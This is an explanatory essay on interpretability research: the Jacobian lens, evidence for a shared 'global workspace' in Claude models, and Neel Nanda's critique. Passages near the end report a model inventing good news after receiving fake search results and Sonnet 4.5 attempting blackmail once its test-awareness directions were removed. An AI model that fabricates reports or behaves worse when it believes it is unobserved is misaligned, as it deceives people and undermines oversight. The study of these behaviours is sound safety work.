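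A label can also depend too much on the task that produced it. The Llama3-8B neuron for multiples of eight looks like a subtraction rule if researchers test it only on subtraction, but the model may have learned it from text about computers. Labels can be too broad as well, as when an arithmetic circuit that worked on simple prompts failed on word problems. A label from one task is therefore weak evidence of what a component does in another, which makes it harder to turn moderate success at interpreting many tasks into strong success.

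A complete list of rules might also be about as long as the model. At the rate Morris and colleagues measured, a model with eight billion weights can store 29 billion bits, which would fill about 1.8 million pages of text at eight bits per character and 2,000 characters per page. Shared structure would shorten the list, as the clock algorithm's five frequencies do for modular addition, but facts about individual people and places have much less structure in common.

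### A shared channel for intermediate results

Researchers could avoid listing every heuristic if many parts of a model exchanged their most important results in a common format. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported evidence for such a format in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that specialised brain processes run in parallel and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts planning where to go shopping with controlling breathing, which the brain does without our noticing.

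Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is a version of the logit lens that corrects for what later layers do. For each layer l, the researchers calculate how a small change in the stream at position t affects the final layer at that position and every later one. They then average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(layer l, position t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by Jₗ and then applying the model's final matrix gives a ranked list of the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Replacing Jₗ with the identity matrix gives the ordinary logit lens.

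Each word also has its own direction in the stream, so the researchers can swap one word's direction for another's. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer became 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

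The steps also appear in order. On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens for Opus 4.5 first ranked 21 at the top about 71 percent of the way through the network, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the last layers.

The shared part of the stream, a combination of these word directions, accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations at any layer, but it has most of the effect on two-step answers. The researchers estimated each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split the estimate into the part that word directions could reproduce and the rest. Swapping the first part changed the answer to the expected one on 61 percent of 90 questions, compared with 28 percent for the rest. The rate for the rest fell to 6 percent when the researchers prevented the change from reaching the word directions.

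Much of the model's ordinary work doesn't depend on this channel. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it named French as the passage's language and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A model can also break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. If someone asks how long the line is, the number appears, and swapping it changes the answer.

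The researchers then removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

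### What the workspace experiments establish

These experiments are consistent with a model that does most of its work in wide, specialised computations and passes a few intermediate results between them through a shared channel. They don't show that every step that depends on an earlier result uses this channel. In one test, the researchers applied 16 kinds of question to countries, months, animals and numbers, and swapped one item for another, such as China for France. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Swaps between countries worked best and swaps between number words worst, perhaps because the model calculates with small numbers outside the shared channel, or because the lens finds the wrong directions for them.

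The most serious alternative explanation is that the model doesn't work through the question in steps. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, raises it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of comments Anthropic invited. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could activate a general "French" direction and a "capital city" direction in parallel, and their sum could point to Paris. Swapping the "French" direction for another country's would then change the answer even though the model never took two steps.

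Nanda thinks a purely parallel sum is unlikely in the Claude models, because swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If the computation were purely parallel, both swaps should work at about the same depth. But when he and two colleagues repeated the experiment on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked better throughout. He suspects that their questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. They replicated several other results, but not those on arithmetic and on planning rhymes, possibly because they made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. The evidence for serial steps through a shared channel is strong for the three Claude models but weak for others.

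The lens also shows values without showing how the model computes them, as Nanda points out. It can show that 21 appears before 42, but not whether the model got 21 from the clock algorithm or from a hundred heuristics. It covers only concepts that match a single token, and a list of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Anthropic's researchers also don't know what puts a concept into the channel, and they can read little in the first third of the layers.

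### The turn to practical aims

Nanda's response also shows that some researchers now think an incomplete interpretability tool is worth having if it helps with a real job, such as finding out why a model did something strange. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards more practical aims. The team had tested sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many rarely active features, and got negative results on practical tasks.

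Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to be moderately useful for this, mainly by suggesting explanations that an investigator can then test. He expects false alarms and missed concepts, and wouldn't be surprised if the lens didn't help in a given investigation. He says almost no existing interpretability method is more reliable. But the lens takes little compute. A lens computed from ten prompts works almost as well as one computed from 1,000, and computing one from four prompts for a model with 397 billion weights took about an hour on eight processors.

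One of Anthropic's audits shows the benefit. An auditing agent gave Claude Opus 4.5 fake search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Instead of mentioning them, the model invented good news about interpretability. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model processed the results, which suggests it took them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through the material it reads. Nanda says this explanation would not have occurred to him on a first reading.

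Interventions are harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in 180 runs of a test that gave it the opportunity. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It also wrote that the situation was a test in only 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent. Nanda cautions that the intervention may simply have stopped the model from writing certain words, and that what a model writes affects what it does next.

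### Different goals need different amounts of understanding

Finding one hidden computation requires the least understanding of a model. An investigator may need only one clue, such as "fake" appearing unexpectedly, and can check it by other means. This can work even if models are mostly wide collections of heuristics, as long as the hidden computation leaves readable intermediate values. A harmful behavior that training had made automatic might leave none, just as line-breaking leaves no readable count. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge this limitation. A lens reading that shows nothing suspicious is therefore not good evidence that a model is safe.

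How far people can trust a model beyond the cases they have tested depends on the mechanism it uses. If it does column subtraction, researchers who have verified the procedure can predict its answers on untested numbers, within the limits of its depth. If it relies on rules for particular ranges and endings, they need to know which rules an unfamiliar problem will activate and which will be missing. They could still estimate how often the model will fail, but they couldn't rule out a combination of rules that gives a wrong answer. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the useful question is which mechanism handles a given task within a model, not whether language models in general understand.

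Full reverse engineering, or strong success, looks like the least achievable goal. If most rules share little structure, no short account of the whole model exists, even if every rule has a correct label. Software could still search a catalogue of billions of rules, for example to find every rule that responds to signs that the model is being tested. People would then rely on the software's summary without understanding the model themselves.

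A serial bottleneck would make the first two goals easier, because a researcher could read or change a few values that everything later depends on. Written chains of thought already provide such a bottleneck. Nanda points out that models need sequential steps for the hardest tasks, which makes them more likely to write intermediate results in the text, where people can read them. He doesn't expect this to last, because larger models can do more in one forward pass.

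Looped models would run more serial steps, so they might have more intermediate values that a lens could detect. But those values would be readable only if the model kept them in a format close to words. Nanda warns that heavy training on reasoning in vectors could make the format drift away from human language.
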